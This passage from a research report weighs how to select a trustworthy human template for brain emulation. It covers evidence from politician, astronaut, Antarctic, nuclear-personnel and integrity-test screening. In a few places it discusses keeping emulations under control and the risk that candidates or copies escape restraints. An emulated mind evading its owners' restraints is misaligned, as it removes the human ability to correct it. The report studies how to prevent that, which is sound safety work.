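The surprise group had only about 40 students, the sums were tiny, and students who knew about the real notes beforehand had longer to plan a theft. Brassiolo and colleagues acknowledge that temptation may matter more when the stakes are high, as they would be for an emulation.

Better rewards don't have to make a workforce worse if recruiters choose well among the applicants. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) advertised career prospects to some potential applicants during a national recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia. This attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only because of the less talented ones. The additional talented applicants cared about others as much as the rest did, and they got the jobs and did them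 better.

### Swedish politicians

Politics is where one might most expect ambition to bring in bad people. Economists have also predicted that it attracts less able people, because they give up less income by entering it. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested the second prediction in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, using records of everyone who stood for the Swedish parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. For men born from 1951 to 1980, they also had results from military tests taken at 18 or 19. The men took these tests before any of them held office, so power cannot have affected their scores.

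Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man on both cognitive ability and leadership, and members of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above him on cognitive ability. Mayors scored as well as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, who earn much more. Family privilege explains little of these high scores, because elected politicians also outscored their own brothers by most of the same margin. The politicians' fathers had incomes close to those of the population as a whole.

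Losing candidates scored only slightly above the population. Councillors scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament higher still, so most of the advantage appears when parties and voters choose among those who have come forward. Swedish parties have a lot of influence over this choice because they rank the candidates on their lists and voters seldom overturn the order. Money matters less at the start of a political career, since most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for meetings.

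These results don't show that the politicians were kind or honest. The leadership score came from a psychologist's interview and covered social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. A calm, energetic manipulator might score well on all four. The results are good evidence that democracies can elect capable people, but in a template for emulation, ability without benevolence would make things worse.

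### Dark traits among leaders

There is less direct evidence of dark traits in leaders than their reputation suggests. The best-known figure for business comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), in which Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and professionals whom American companies had chosen for management training. About 4% reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1% of the public. That is only eight people, so the true figure for such a group could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, and people picked for training are not a random sample of managers. In the employers' ratings, which are more useful, people with higher psychopathy scores came across as charismatic and creative but got poor marks for teamwork and results.

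Larger reviews find weaker links. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined many studies and found that psychopathic tendencies had a correlation of less than 0.1 with becoming a leader. In *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), Emily Grijalva and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link for narcissism, largely because narcissists are more extraverted. Even with a correlation of 0.1, leaders chosen at a rate of one in a million would score only about half a standard deviation above average on the trait. Many of these studies also measure leadership of a team of colleagues, which is very different from leading a country.

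Heads of government rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them. Ashley Watts and colleagues did this for 42 American presidents in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (2013). They found that presidents had more grandiose narcissism than the public, and that the more narcissistic presidents tended to be rated greater but also to behave less ethically. But the experts already knew what each president did in office, and may have inferred his personality from that. The ratings also cannot show whether narcissists seek the presidency or the presidency makes people narcissistic.

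### Recruiting a template

The average gaps in these studies are mostly modest, but they make a larger difference at the extremes. Suppose dishonesty follows a bell curve. If a pool of applicants is 0.2 standard deviations more dishonest than the public, as in India, about 3.6% of them will be more than two standard deviations above the public's average. If the pool is 0.25 standard deviations more honest than the public, as in Denmark, the share is about 1.2%. Recruiters who copied the Danish conditions would therefore start with about a third as many highly dishonest candidates as in an Indian pool of the same size.

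Low pay would help less in selecting templates than it does in selecting Danish civil servants. It keeps out people who want money, but the main attraction of being emulated might be power or a longer life. A large payment to the template's family could still do harm by attracting people who are desperate or whose relatives are pressing them.

Limiting what an emulation could do with its position is more promising. In Bogotá, the task attracted more honest people when there was nothing worth stealing. If candidates knew that auditors would inspect an emulation's work and that it could never own the computers it ran on, those who wanted to exploit the role might not apply. Better restraints would then make recruitment safer too. But this works only if candidates believe the restraints will hold, and the most ambitious might expect to escape them.

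A call for volunteers that emphasized authority over thousands of copies would probably put off gentle people, as the prison advertisement seems to have done. Recruiters could emphasize the duties instead, but it would be wrong to hide the authority from people deciding whether to die for the role. Keeping templates anonymous would make the role less appealing to narcissists who want fame, but it would also stop former colleagues and spouses from coming forward with what they know.

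Such people can have a lot of relevant experience. Carnahan and McFarland quote testimony about Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. Two of the ringleaders had volunteered for its high-security wing, and their commander agreed because they had worked in prisons at home. He learned only afterwards that one of them had lost a previous prison job over similar behaviour.

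Nomination by others would use this knowledge, as Swedish parties do when they rank people they have worked with for years. The findings on managers in Babiak's study suggest asking people who have worked alongside or under a candidate, because they are harder to charm than those who have only watched the candidate's presentations. But nominators may act in their own interests. A company that owned the computers might nominate its most loyal employee, and a ruling party its most loyal member.

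Recruiters could also approach people who had never thought of applying, but these people would still select themselves by accepting or refusing. If only 1% accepted, they could be as unusual as the most eager 1% of volunteers. If half accepted, their average Machiavellianism would be about 0.14 standard deviations above the public's, on the upload survey's figures. A lottery has the same weakness, since the people drawn can refuse. If the scan were fatal, nearly all of them would refuse, and forcing them would be murder. Drafting reluctant people therefore makes sense mainly if scanning becomes safe. Even then, recruiters should not treat reluctance as proof of good character, because ambitious candidates will fake it once they know it helps.

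## How astronauts and Antarctic crews are chosen

Space agencies and polar programmes have spent decades choosing among candidates who badly want the job, and they cannot easily replace anyone once a crew has left. They also find out how the people they picked turned out, so their record gives some idea of how much careful selection can achieve.

### From thousands of applicants to ten astronauts

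NASA (2025) chose its latest class of ten from more than 8,000 applicants. The process took 18 months from when applications opened in March 2024, according to NASA's timetable. Applications for the next class closed on 3 December 2026, and NASA has not yet published how many it received. collectSPACE's *NASA is recruiting new astronauts who could help build a moon base* (2026) lists the requirements as US citizenship, at least three years' professional experience, and either an advanced technical or medical qualification or test pilot training.

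*NASA's Behavioral Health and Performance Services for Long Duration Human Spaceflight Missions*, by the NASA psychiatrist Beven, gives the most detailed account of the psychological side of astronaut selection and covers the class of 2021.

| Stage | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Application | More than 12,000 | Candidates applied online |
| Qualified | 2,689 | Staff checked applications against the basic requirements |
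| Highly qualified | 400 | Reviewers compared the remaining applications |
| First round | 120 | Psychological tests and a first interview |
| Second round | 30 | Team exercises, psychiatric interviews and full medical examinations |
| Selected | 10 | Training began |

Applicants in the first round spent about six hours on tests of personality, reasoning and judgement. Psychologists used the results mainly to decide what to ask later. NASA keeps the tests secret so that applicants cannot prepare for them. The second round took ten applicants a week. Each did tasks alone under time pressure, then joined team exercises, one of which was designed to overload them mentally. Psychologists watched, and the applicants rated one another.

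Each finalist then had a three-and-a-half-hour interview with a psychologist and a psychiatrist, who had to agree on their conclusions. Other NASA specialists moved between the interview rooms to keep the standards consistent.

*HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process* (2025), from KBR, the contractor that helps run the process, gives more detail on the latest round. Some exercises took place in mock-ups of the International Space Station and others outdoors on rocky ground. Trainers also put applicants through group workouts until they were physically and mentally exhausted, while serving astronauts watched. The astronauts found that this gave them a different view of the applicants, presumably because exhausted people find it harder to keep up a good impression.

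Japan's space agency has gone further by locking its finalists up together. In *Packing for Mars* (2010), the science writer Mary Roach describes ten of them spending a week in an isolation chamber near Tokyo, under constant camera observation. One task was to fold a thousand paper cranes each. They strung the cranes in the order they made them, so psychologists could check whether the folding got worse as boredom and deadline pressure grew.

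NASA's exercises last hours, and Beven mentions isolation chambers only as a possible way to test crews for Mars. A week of confinement seems a better test of patience than an interview, since few people can keep up an act all day for seven days. But the finalists knew about the cameras and when they would get out.

### Screening out and selecting in

NASA's interviewers make two separate judgements. In the first, known as screening out, they look for psychiatric disorders. The psychiatrist asks about all the major diagnoses and advises a medical board, which can disqualify the applicant. NASA has historically disqualified about 2% of applicants at this stage. In the second, known as selecting in, they rate how well a healthy person would suit the job, using six qualities: self-regulation, resilience, teamwork, living in a small group, solving practical problems, and the ability both to lead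 and to follow. The selection board receives this rating as advice and can overrule it.

For many years NASA's psychological selection only screened for disorders, according to Holland (2000), a NASA psychologist. The agency added the second judgement as it prepared to send crews to live on a space station for months.

Screening out people with psychiatric diagnoses would be of limited use in choosing someone to emulate, because a person can be highly manipulative without qualifying for any diagnosis. Selecting in people with desirable qualities could help more, but the selectors would have to know which qualities to look for. NASA chose its list in 2014 by analysing future missions with the help of veteran space station astronauts. Nobody has been emulated yet, so the first selectors would have to guess what the role demands. NASA's list would not be enough, since it does not include honesty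 or restraint in using power.

### Predicting who copes with an Antarctic winter

There are too few astronauts to show whether such ratings predict much. Antarctic stations provide larger samples, because small crews have spent the winter there, cut off from outside help, every year for decades. The largest of the main studies, *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments* by Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, covers 657 American men who wintered there between 1963 and 1974.

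During screening, the men had answered questionnaires on their background, their personality and what they wanted from other people. The researchers compared these answers, along with crew size and the harshness of the station, with three measures of how each man coped. These were ratings by supervisors and crewmates, crewmates' nominations of the ideal person to spend a winter with, and the man's own reports of depressive symptoms.

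Together, the predictors explained 9–17% of the variation in these measures, which corresponds to a multiple correlation (the square root) of about 0.30 to 0.41. This probably overstates how well the questionnaires could predict these measures, because the predictors also included conditions at the station and because a formula nearly always fits the people it was derived from better than it fits new ones. But the men had all passed screening, and correlations tend to be lower in a group whose least suitable members have been removed.

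Correlations of this size can still help a lot. Suppose a programme accepts the top-scoring tenth of its applicants, and the worst 5% of all applicants would fail badly. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.30 would reduce the failure rate among those accepted from 5% to about 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.5%. That would be a great improvement for a polar station, but it is less reassuring when everything depends on a single template.

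Palinkas and colleagues found that men did better if they had served in the military, were emotionally stable and introverted, and had little desire for affection. They also did better if they were less conscientious. Few employers would look for that trait, so selectors relying on common sense might have turned away some of the best candidates.

The British Antarctic Survey provided a better test of questionnaires because it did not use them to choose people. Its panel, whose members had experience of Antarctic winters, relied on interviews and a medical examination. From 1999, researchers also asked applicants to complete nine psychological questionnaires, but did not show the panel the answers. People with poor scores could therefore still get the job, and the researchers could see how they did.

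*Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005) gives early results for one of the questionnaires. Earlier research on pilots and isolated crews had found that the best performers were ambitious and hard-working but also considerate and not aggressive, a profile called the "right stuff". The panel did not favour people with this profile, who made up 36% of those it chose for the winter and 46% of those it rejected.

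Station commanders later rated 74 of the people who had gone. High ratings went to 44% of people with the right stuff (12 people) and 38% of those with low ambition and little warmth (14 people). The difference is in the expected direction, but far too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Orre and colleagues conclude that the profile did not predict the ratings. They also see a tendency for commanders to prefer people with low ambition and little warmth, because more of them got high ratings, but that group was larger.

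*Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel* (Grant, Eriksen and colleagues, 2007) reports the final results for 348 applicants. Commanders rated 140 of them. The panel's choices hardly agreed with the questionnaires. People rated as exceptional scored higher on openness to experience (odds ratio 5.2), and those rated as poor scored higher on a measure of hostility (odds ratio 4.2). Women did better than men but were less likely to get the job, so the panel seems to have been biased despite its experience.

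An odds ratio of 4.2 is less impressive than it sounds. If 15% of a crew do poorly, about the share in the early results, and half the crew count as hostile, then about 23% of the hostile half would do poorly, compared with 7% of the others. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. A station that rejected everyone in the hostile half would turn away more than three adequate people for each poor performer.

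Using nine questionnaires also makes it more likely that a strong result arose by chance, and findings from other countries differ somewhat. The Psychologist describes a French study in which the better performers were less extraverted and assertive, and an Italian one that emphasized emotional stability and resistance to stress. A commander's opinion is also an imperfect measure of performance. When Orre and colleagues interviewed 85 people on their way home, some complained of friendships between leaders and particular subordinates. A commander might well give such friends better ratings.

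Among American winter crews, questionnaires completed during the winter predicted mood and performance better than those completed before departure. Someone choosing a template has only evidence like the pre-departure questionnaires, unless they can first run a trial with a copy.

### Lisa Nowak's arrest

Lisa Nowak, a Navy officer, joined NASA's astronaut corps in 1996 and flew on the space shuttle in July 2006. Applicants in that period went through two psychological screenings of two hours each, according to SpaceNews. After that, doctors watched for signs of distress at astronauts' annual check-ups, but NASA did not require regular psychological examinations.

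On 5 February 2007, police in Florida arrested Nowak. She had driven from Houston to Orlando to confront Colleen Shipman, an Air Force captain who was dating the astronaut William Oefelein. Nowak had had an affair with him. At Orlando's airport she pepper-sprayed Shipman through a car window. Nowak eventually pleaded guilty to burglary of a car and to battery, and a judge sentenced her to a year's probation.

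NASA's *Johnson Space Center (JSC) Internal Review Findings* describes how managers looked for signs that might have allowed them to intervene. They questioned the doctors who had looked after Nowak's and Oefelein's shuttle crews and went through Nowak's medical and behavioural records. SpaceNews quotes their conclusion that neither contained any indication of a problem. This is weak evidence that there was nothing to notice, because nobody had been examining her regularly.

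A separate committee of outside experts reviewed astronauts' health care, though it did not review Nowak's records. NASA responded to the committee's report by promising an astronaut code of conduct and yearly behavioural health evaluations for everyone eligible to fly. The NASA Office of Inspector General later confirmed that astronauts were having these evaluations. By then, two psychiatrists and three psychologists were looking after the astronauts.

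Some people doubted the change was worthwhile. Two days after the arrest, officials were still defending the existing system, and SpaceNews quoted the psychiatrist Terry McGuire, who called yearly evaluations "gilding the lily". NASA accepted the committee's more modest claim that evaluations cannot predict an "act of passion" but can identify people at higher risk so they can get help.

The new evaluation might have helped Nowak, since it covers mood, sleep, family life and relations with colleagues. But it depends on what astronauts will tell someone whose opinion can ground them. The astronaut Joe Kerwin once joked to a NASA psychologist that crews would not be happy until someone strangled the last psychologist with the entrails of the last flight surgeon.

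NASA watches crews on the space station more closely. Every two weeks, each astronaut has a private video call with a psychiatrist or psychologist, usually for 15 to 20 minutes. About once a month, they also take a short computer test of memory and attention. Beven reports no physical fights, psychosis or major depression in space, though three Soviet missions ended early for partly psychological reasons. Selection, monitoring and the presence of mission control may have contributed to this good record, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

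### Nine people at SANAE IV

SANAE IV, South Africa's Antarctic base, had a failure much sooner after selection. Nine people were due to spend 13 months there from February 2025. The environment department, which runs the base, said all nine had passed background and reference checks, a medical examination and a psychometric evaluation.

The supply ship left for Antarctica on 1 February, and by 27 February the department had received a report of an assault (department statement, *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica*). The minister, Dion George, confirmed that a team member had attacked the team's leader after an argument (Report Focus News, 2025). The public learned of it in March through an email from the base pleading for help. Its author accused the man of making a death threat and feared becoming the next victim (ABC News, *Fear at isolated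 Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats*). The department also opened an investigation into alleged sexual harassment but denied reports of sexual assault (The Citizen, *South Africans misbehaving in Antarctica*).

The department brought nobody home, but counsellors and mediators spoke to the team remotely almost every day. The man apologized in writing and agreed to further psychological evaluation. A disciplinary process was under way by 25 March, when Modise (2025) reported on the case. The department does not appear to have announced any change to its screening since.

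It is unclear whether the screening failed. The Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) reports that the email's writer said people had raised concerns about the man while he could still have gone home on the ship. The department denied this and said it would have immediately replaced anyone responsible for such incidents. If the writer was right, a few weeks of living together revealed what the tests had missed, and the mistake was to ignore it, but if the department was right, the man gave no warning until after the ship had left.

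### Using these methods to choose a template

Anyone choosing a person to emulate could copy most of NASA's procedure. Thirty finalists could spend weeks together, exhausted and under observation, and then rate one another. The whole process would take a year or two and would probably cost very little compared with the scan. The Antarctic results suggest that it would remove many unsuitable people, provided the selectors knew which traits to screen out.

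That condition is hard to meet because the jobs are so different. An astronaut spends a few months on a station where controllers on the ground direct most of the work, and even a mission commander has authority over only a handful of colleagues. NASA therefore looks for people who cooperate under supervision. An emulation with a thousand copies and no fixed term might have little need to cooperate with anyone. Some qualities that make good astronauts could even be dangerous, since resilience and discipline would help a person who wanted to escape control. Choosing someone because they follow orders well is also safe only if the orders are good.

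Monitoring would have to change too. An emulation running at ten times human speed would experience twenty weeks between fortnightly conversations with a psychologist, and ten years between yearly evaluations. But a worried owner could pause an emulation at once, an option South African officials didn't have in the middle of an Antarctic season.

Learning from mistakes would also be difficult. NASA has selected 370 astronaut candidates since 1959. If Nowak's case is the only failure of its kind, the observed rate is 1 in 370, but with a single case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 67. To have a good chance of showing that a new test had halved a rate of 1 in 370, NASA would need to follow about 17,000 astronauts chosen with the test and another 17,000 chosen without it. Researchers can instead study milder problems such as poor ratings or low mood,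 as the Antarctic studies did, but it is far from certain that the people who struggle through a polar winter are the ones who would abuse power.

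## Screening for honesty: nuclear weapons staff, security clearances and integrity tests

NASA and the polar programmes mainly want to know who will cope. The US military also worries about betrayal and breakdown among the people who guard, repair and could fire its nuclear weapons. It checks their conduct repeatedly, while many private employers try to measure honesty with a questionnaire. Both methods have long track records, and a programme choosing a template for emulation could use both.

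### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

Most people with access to American nuclear weapons, or to the systems that would carry an order to use them, need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, sets the current rules. Missile crews and staff who handle launch codes hold critical positions, which combine access with technical knowledge. Crane operators and many armed guards hold controlled positions, which involve access without that knowledge.

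A certifying official decides whether to certify each candidate after reading the personnel file and interviewing the candidate in person. Investigators look into the candidate's background, medical staff review the health records, and every candidate takes drug tests. The official looks for problems such as dishonesty, debts, crimes, heavy drinking, mental disorders and breaches of security, then makes "an overall common sense judgment". Unlike NASA, the military does not require a standard personality test.

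Checks continue throughout the job. Certified staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might make them unreliable, and they agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. People in designated command and control posts also face random polygraph tests.

If something looks wrong, the official can suspend a person immediately, for three months at a time and up to a year, while investigating. To remove someone permanently, the official has to give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision. Losing confidence in the person is reason enough, even without proof of misconduct. The owner of an emulation might want a similar rule, because by the time there was proof, it could be too late to act.

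Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, obtained the programme's figures for 1975 to 1990. The table shows some of them.

| Year | People in the programme | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

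Over the 16 years, officials decertified 66,133 people, or about 4% of staff per year. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of decertifications, mental or character problems for 20%, crimes and contempt for authority for 16%, and poor attitude for 15%. Alcohol and negligence made up the rest. Abrams attributes most of the fall in the 1980s to the drug testing that the military introduced in 1981. The programme is much smaller now. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, an audit for the US Congress, counted 10,603 people in it at the end of 2016, though by then the Air Force was certifying another 36,464 security staff under a separate standard.

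Everyone who was decertified had passed the initial screening. Some had probably changed since they joined, and others had hidden something. If the risk stayed at 4% a year, about a third of any intake would lose their certification within ten years. A single assessment before the scan would miss the kinds of problems that the military finds by reassessing people.

The 1990 figure counts people whom officials removed during the year, including some whose only fault was a poor attitude, and nobody knows how many unreliable people the officials missed. It therefore doesn't support Abrams's further inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time.

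### What colleagues did not report

Some of the misses were at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, which had about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified men connected with the base killed themselves or other people. One was an 18-year-old Marine, Patrick Jelly, who shot himself in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Another was Shyam Drizpaul, who worked with the missile-firing controls on the submarine *Michigan*. According to the Navy, he shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. Investigators then learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and had told people he was a trained assassin.

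Recent reviews of the four men had found no problems. Abrams chose Bangor because of this cluster of deaths, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the programme fails, but they show how it can fail. In at least two of them, there were clear warning signs that nobody passed on to the officials who could have acted.

In *NC3 Insider Threats*, Schouten (2019) describes colleagues' unwillingness to report one another as a major obstacle to preventing harm by insiders. He also thinks people who turn against an organization after joining are probably more common than those who join to harm it, which makes continued monitoring even more important than initial screening.

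Security clearances have a similar weakness. American investigators look closely at applicants' finances because debt can tempt people to sell secrets. Schouten cites a study by the Pentagon's Personnel and Security Research Center in which 74% of Americans who began spying in the 1980s did it for money alone, compared with 7% of those who spied between 1990 and 2007. In the later group, 57% acted out of divided loyalties and 22% because they were disgruntled. A credit check would miss most of these people, as well as a template candidate who planned to seize power for a cause.

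No certified American has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authority, but screening is only part of the reason. When Abrams was writing, firing a land-based missile took four officers in two control centres, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to block the launch. The programme's rules are also written on the assumption that officials will sometimes certify the wrong person. For example, two people with only interim certification may not form a two-person team. Two copies of one emulation would make an even worse team because they would share the same flaws.

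### How far the validity of integrity tests has fallen

Few employers can investigate an applicant's whole life, so many use integrity tests. In overt tests, applicants answer direct questions about their views on stealing, and sometimes about whether they have stolen. In personality-based tests, they answer questions about traits such as dependability, and the purpose is less obvious.

Early reviews were encouraging, even though dishonest people might be expected to lie on an overt test. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 correlations between test scores and behaviour at work in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), a project for the same Pentagon centre. They published the results as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They estimated the validity of integrity tests at 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of performance and 0.47 for predicting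 counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, absence, drug abuse and violence. The second figure is an average, and true validity varied so much between studies (a standard deviation of 0.37) that some tests may have been nearly useless.

The correlations in the original studies were much lower. In studies that tested people first and rated their performance later, the average was 0.19, which the researchers corrected to 0.31. They had two reasons for raising it. Supervisors' ratings are inconsistent, which hides part of any real relationship. Studies may also include only people who did well enough on the test to get the job, which tends to lower correlations, as it may have done among the Antarctic crews. If applicants' scores are spread U times as widely as those of the people studied, the standard correction for this turns an observed correlation r into

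r × U / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With U at 1.5, a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.29. With U at 1, it stays at 0.20.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier reviews had often made this correction too large. Many of the studies tested people who already had the job and had been hired without the test, so U was probably close to 1. Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The estimate for integrity tests fell from 0.41 to 0.31, according to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*.

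A larger drop came from stricter selection of studies. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, included only the 104 studies that met professional standards. They estimated validity at 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour. The estimate for counterproductive behaviour was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employers' records, and 0.11 when other people reported it.

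The figure for self-reports is probably too high, because someone who lies on the test can tell the same lies in the follow-up survey. The figure for employers' records may be too low, because, as Ones and colleagues point out, employers do not catch every thief. The lower figures seem the safer guide for choosing a template, because the candidates to worry about are good liars, and self-reports are no use for finding them.

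### The argument over publishers' data

Much of the early evidence came from companies that sell the tests. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers and developers of all 43 integrity tests then known to be in use in the United States and included their unpublished reports. Publishers have a motive to withhold disappointing results. Among the studies that Van Iddekinge and colleagues accepted, the average validity for job performance was 0.27 in those by publishers and 0.12 in the rest. Selective reporting could explain this gap, though publishers may also have had better data.

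In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, the earlier reviewers Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the new review used only part of the available data and included questionnaires that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), writing for the publishers, also objected, and thought the new review's cautious conclusions came from its limited scope.

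Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review met their standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously good results. Validities were as high as 0.80 in studies that compared the tests with polygraph results, but this shows only that the tests agree with polygraphs, which are also of doubtful accuracy.

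Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to reconcile the two reviews by comparing only the most relevant studies, which had tested real applicants and later measured their behaviour without relying on self-reports. The reviews still disagreed, and they thought neither the exclusion of studies nor the statistical corrections was likely to explain why. They could not find the cause because neither review had published all the individual results it used. Anyone who develops a test for templates should therefore publish the data behind it, including the failures, even if a company owns the test.

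### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test performs poorly when the people it is meant to detect are rare. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gave the best-known example in its 2003 report on the polygraph, a machine that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. In that example, an agency gives a polygraph test to all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies.

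If the examiners set the pass mark to catch 80% of the spies, 8 spies fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. Only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The agency could avoid most of these false alarms by failing only the people with the most suspicious results. About 39 loyal employees would then fail, but only 2 spies would be caught. The other 8 would keep their jobs and could point to a clean result.

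The council assumed a fairly accurate test for its example. It concluded that real polygraphs are not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

### Choosing one person from a thousand

These false positives are much less of a problem for someone choosing a template. An agency has to decide what to do about every employee who fails, and it cannot dismiss 1,600 people to get rid of 8. But selectors who need only one template can reject anyone they have doubts about.

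Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of whom 10 are dangerous, and the test again catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 16% of the others. It removes 8 dangerous candidates and about 158 harmless ones. That leaves 2 dangerous people among roughly 834. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of dangerous people caught and f the share of harmless people rejected, the chance that a person who passes is dangerous is

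b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The chance that someone who passes is dangerous is therefore 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.8316), or about 0.24%, compared with 1% before the test. The 158 harmless people who fail lose little by being rejected, particularly if the scan would have killed them. Selectors should still keep the results confidential, because being falsely labelled "dangerous" could ruin someone's career.

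The benefit nearly disappears if dangerous candidates fake well. If the test catches only 20% of them and still rejects 16% of the others, 8 dangerous people remain among about 840, and the risk is 0.95%. The test would then do more harm than good if the selectors relaxed other precautions because of it.

Published validities suggest which case is more realistic. The table assumes that dangerousness and test scores both follow bell curves, and that the 10 dangerous candidates are the most extreme 1%. The third and fourth columns use a pass mark that wrongly rejects 16% of the harmless candidates. In the last column, the selectors consider only the 100 people with the best scores.

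| Validity | Where the figure comes from | Dangerous people caught | Risk for someone who passes | Risk among the best 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Van Iddekinge and colleagues, employers' records | 28% | 0.86% | 0.45% |
| 0.32 | Van Iddekinge and colleagues, all measures of misconduct | 45% | 0.66% | 0.13% |
| 0.47 | Ones and colleagues | 62% | 0.45% | 0.02% |
| 0.62 | Needed to catch 80% | 80% | 0.24% | Under 0.01% |

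Even in the most favourable review, the validity of integrity tests is well below what is needed to catch 80%. But strict selection makes up for much of this shortfall. Choosing from the 100 best scorers on a test with a validity of only 0.15 gives the same risk as using the 0.47 test with the lenient pass mark.

However, choosing only the top scorers backfires if the best liars get the best scores. Suppose 8 of the 10 dangerous candidates know which answers the selectors want, and all eight score in the top 100. A person drawn from that group would then have an 8% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% for a person drawn from all 1,000 candidates without a test. When candidates can fake a test, it is safer to use it only to remove people with bad scores and to ignore differences among the rest.

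Screening also requires enough candidates. If only 20 people were willing to undergo a fatal scan, rejecting most of them would leave too few, and selectors might lower their standards to have anyone to scan.

### Tests that a liar could not pass

Althaus and Baumann want measures of malevolence that people cannot fake. They think the most dangerous people combine cruelty with self-control. Such people rarely go to prison or see a therapist, so they are seldom diagnosed, and some take care to appear the opposite of what they are. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless.

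Screeners could ask people who have known the candidate for years. This is harder to prepare for than an interview, because candidates cannot change how they treated former subordinates. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that it is not foolproof, because a malevolent person may have charmed some acquaintances and could bribe or pressure others.

Background investigations are harder to manipulate because they can turn up facts that the candidate's friends do not know. Applicants for a top-secret clearance already put up with interviews of their former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, checks of their psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph test. Althaus and Baumann note that people accept this when the stakes are high, though nobody would for an ordinary job. They also suggest hiring private investigators.

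The third possibility is to measure the body's reactions. A brain scanner might show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when watching a person or an animal in pain. To calibrate such a test, developers would need examples of malevolent people, and the obvious ones are diagnosed psychopaths, many of them in prison. A test calibrated on impulsive criminals might miss someone who schemes patiently. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this problem and say the method would need much more research.

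Combining methods would help if they failed for different reasons. Suppose selectors use two tests, each of which misses 20% of dangerous candidates and rejects 16% of the others. If the errors are unrelated, only 4% of the dangerous candidates pass both, and the risk for someone who passes falls to about 0.06%. But a charming liar may fool former colleagues and investigators in the same way, and then the second test adds much less. An investigator who traces a candidate's finances, or seeks out people the candidate did not suggest, is more likely to catch someone the first test missed.

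A trusted test of malevolence could do great harm if misused. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths. A company could just as easily fail every candidate who might refuse its orders. Selectors could reduce this danger by having several independent teams score the same evidence without knowing whose it was.

Althaus and Baumann also worry about discrimination. Testing people for traits they were born with and cannot change may be unfair to those who have never harmed anyone, and judging them by a brain scan instead of their conduct seems worse. They reply that employers already select for inborn traits such as intelligence. The objection is also weaker for templates than for ordinary jobs, because nobody has a right to become the template for thousands of powerful copies and everyone else has a strong interest in who does.

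Progress since 2020 has been slow. Psychologists have studied involuntary responses, such as changes in pupil size and the startle reflex, and have designed questionnaires that make people choose between equally flattering statements. Measures that are hard to fake tend to be less precise. *Selected Reports*, from PERSEREC, the Pentagon centre that studied spies, lists a 2023 research note on the dark traits in hiring and dismissal, so defence officials have at least taken an interest. But as of 2026, nobody appears to have produced a manipulation-proof test of malevolence that is ready for choosing leaders.

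Some police forces use a cruder method, staging situations in which officers could steal or take a bribe and watching what they do. Officers find it hard to fake honesty in these tests because they don't know which situations are real. Candidates who had just applied to become a template would be on their guard, so selectors would have to stage the tests over several years or before anyone announced the programme.

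### Behaviour when nobody can punish

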